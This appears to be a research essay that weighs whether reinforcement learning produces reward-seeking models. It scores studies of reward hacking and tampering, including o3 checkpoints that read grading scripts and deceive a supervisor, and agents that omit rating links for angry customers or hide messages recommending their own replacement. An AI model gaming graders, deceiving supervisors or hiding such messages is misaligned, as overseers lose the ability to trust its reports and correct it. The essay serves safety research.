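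There is also a little evidence from another developer, Anthropic, which found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not, and that this distinction grew during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Suppressing that representation should have made little difference if the model ignored its grader. But a model can use information about a grader to do its job, so this is weaker evidence than how a model behaves when the grader and the developers conflict.

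Exploit rates vary widely with the task. GPT-5's rate was 76% on one set of impossible problems and 2.9% on another. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models in eight settings. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%, which counts as another hit for the prediction.

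Some of their settings come closer to reward-seeking than hard-coded tests do. In one, a customer service agent must send each customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for angry customers than for happy ones. In another, an email assistant can hide a message recommending that the user replace it. But exploits increased far more in coding, by an average of 301%, than elsewhere, where they increased by 43%. This fits the habit view, since the training included a lot of coding, though a reward-seeking model might also be most alert to graders in coding.

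The 23-fold difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero that *EvalSafetyGap* cites comes from Thaman's study, so a scorer should count that result once. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with R1, a different model from the same family, and found a rise of only 56%. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size depends on the test and on the rest of the training.

A better test of the two views is whether exploits spread to unfamiliar tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed checkers very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. After training on some exploits, they became much better at new ones only when asked to look for them. GPT-OSS models improved at new ones whether or not they were asked. The trainers of Redwood's models also found that exploits spread unevenly. The models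 cheated readily in environments similar to those they had trained in, but in others they tried one idea and gave up, or never looked for the file that set their reward. In one such test, the few times a model found that file, it exploited it successfully. The trainers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and had no general drive to maximize reward. But a weak drive combined with a lack of persistence would produce much the same behavior.

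### Whether o3 meets Turner's criteria

Turner noted in 2025 that nobody had data on models that pursue reward without tampering. The o3 experiment now provides some, so it is the obvious candidate to refute his prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

| Turner's condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A credible published result | Yes | Apollo Research and OpenAI published it, and a major lab's technical report is enough |
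| Takes reward without task completion more than 70% of the time, across diverse contexts | No | One test comes close, but the contexts are not diverse |
| Emerged from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations | Probably | The run was an ordinary one for improving capabilities, and the invented documents described only what graders reward |
| Tries to influence the reward signal itself | No | Doing what a grader likes is not tampering with it |

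Turner's condition about choices needs the most care. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it avoided breaking a promise 91% of the time and usually left the task undone. That looks like choosing reward over task completion, at a rate well above the 70% threshold. But the early checkpoint avoided breaking a promise 76% of the time under the same beliefs, which would also pass. It did so 60% of the time even when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, which means that much of its honesty had nothing to do with reward. To apply the condition sensibly, a scorer would have to consider how much the rate changes with the model's beliefs about the grader, as well as whether it passes 70%. Most of the study's other tests measure coding style, and the model can finish the task in any of the styles, so these tests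 don't make it choose between reward and task completion.

The one objection to the training condition is that the researchers trained the checkpoints further on the invented documents before testing them, which a supporter of Turner might call non-standard. The objection is weak because both checkpoints were trained on the same kind of documents and only the late one responded strongly.

Turner's prediction stands because the results don't meet the tampering condition, and his second prediction stands with it. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of samples on some tests, but reading a grader doesn't change it. The broken promise deceived a supervisor who had no part in assigning reward. The result still matters for Turner's 2022 essay, whose definition of a reward optimizer didn't require tampering. A model that showed the late checkpoint's pattern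 in ten different kinds of task would fit that definition quite well.

### The scorecard

The ratios below are rough judgements comparing the reward view with the habit view, and a ratio above 1 favours the reward view. The sceptic and the advocate are imaginary, but each makes assumptions a reasonable person could defend.

| Evidence | Result for the claim | Sceptic | Middle | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
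| Tampering in the 2024 study | Miss | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Later tests of tampering | Mixed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Growth of o3's grader gap | Hit | 1.2 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader | Suggestive | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| More exploits after reinforcement learning | Hit | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Uneven spread of exploits to new tasks | Mixed | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| **All rows multiplied** | | **0.08** | **1.9** | **134** |
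| **Belief in the reward view, from even odds** | | **7%** | **65%** | **99%** |

For the 2024 study, the sceptic compares the reward view with a rival view that habits spread a little, while the advocate compares it with the view that they don't spread at all. For the later tests, the sceptic cites all the models that could have tampered but didn't, while the advocate cites o3 and the dummy test program.

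The middle figure for o3 is based on a 60% chance that the gap would grow if the reward view is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong, which gives a ratio of 3. The sceptic suspects the late checkpoint was better at remembering the documents, and lowers the ratio to 1.2. The advocate thinks a 62-point change in the predicted direction on an honesty test would be very surprising if the habit view were right.

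An increase in exploits after training is nearly as likely on one view as on the other. The sceptic sets the likelihood ratio slightly below 1 because models that pursued reward should exploit almost any loophole they notice, whereas the Claude 4.5 models did not exploit Thaman's standard ones. For the uneven spread of exploits to new tasks, the advocate sets the ratio no higher than 1, supposing that the models lacked the skill or persistence to find new loopholes.

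### Changing the assumptions

The two rows on tampering and the row on exploits after reinforcement learning change sign between the sceptic and the advocate, so each side can cite these results as support without making an arithmetic error. The rows on o3 and Claude Fable 5 never favour the habit view, although the sceptic scores the Claude Fable 5 row as neutral. The row on the uneven spread of exploits never favours the reward view.

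The sceptic and the advocate both start at 50% and use the same evidence but finish 92 percentage points apart. The 2024 study contributes most to the gap, because their ratios for it differ by a factor of 7, slightly more than for o3. Conceding one row would still leave them far apart. Accepting the advocate's ratio for o3 would raise the sceptic's belief from 7% to 34%, while accepting the sceptic's ratio would lower the advocate's belief only from 99% to 95%.

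The middle column depends heavily on a single experiment, the one on o3. Without it, the combined ratio falls from 1.9 to 0.6, and belief in the reward view falls from 65% to 39%. The verdict deserves little weight because removing one training run reverses it. Repeating the experiment on another developer's model would be more informative than another dozen studies of cheating on tests, each with a ratio near 1.1.

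The columns also treat the rows as independent, which isn't quite right, because Thaman's data bear on both tampering and exploits, and Redwood's models appear in two rows. In addition, the sceptic and the advocate each chose the most favourable defensible number in every row. Combining judgements that all lean the same way produces far more confidence than any single judgement warrants, so 7% and 99% are better read as limits than as anyone's considered opinion.

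### Something near a reward optimizer

The two views leave out a possibility that one commenter raised in reply to Turner. The commenter thinks current evidence counts against pure reward optimizers but suggests that reinforcement learning turns sufficiently capable AIs at least partly into something similar. On this account, o3 pursues the goal of "solving the task", where what counts as solving it is closer to what earned reward in training than to what people intended. Such a model might rewrite a test to make it pass, but it would probably not overwrite the number that records its reward. It might not pursue that goal at all outside certain kinds of coding.

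The intermediate view fits the results better than the other two. Suppose it gave a 60% chance to a low but detectable rate of tampering in the 2024 study, and a 60% chance to a growing grader gap in o3. Under the middle column's assumptions, the pure reward view gives these results 25% and 60%, and the habit view gives them about 35% and 20%. If we started with equal belief in all three views, these two results would leave the intermediate view at about 62%, the pure reward view at 26% and the habit view at 12%.

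But the commenter already knew about tampering and cheating when proposing the view, and the view's 60% for the o3 experiment is made up. So the view deserves much less credit than the calculation suggests. It is also vague about what a model will count as "the task", so a defender could stretch the term to cover almost any exploit.

Which of these views is right may not matter much in practice. Another commenter asked how plans should change if a model games its tests but would not overwrite its reward register, since a deployed model usually has none. One answer was that developers facing a pure reward optimizer should work harder to secure the reward mechanism, and that future systems may keep learning from reward after release.

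Existing transcripts can't easily separate the views. In one, a user asks a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but the model can see that the grader rewards even ones, and it decides to satisfy the grader. That choice could come from a desire for reward or from a belief that the grader defines the task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a minimal setting for varying such details, for instance by telling the model that it is in a test of reward hacking. The results are hard to interpret because the model repeatedly considers nearly every plausible reading of its situation.

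A better test would give a model three options: do the task honestly, fake the test results, or skip the task and write a higher number directly into its reward record. The last option would give the most reward, and the researchers would make this clear to the model. A pure reward optimizer should change the number. A model that aims to solve the task should work or fake the results, even for less reward. On the habit view, the choice should depend mainly on which actions training had rewarded, so the test needs models that have never had the chance to edit a reward record. Each side could state its probabilities for the three choices now.
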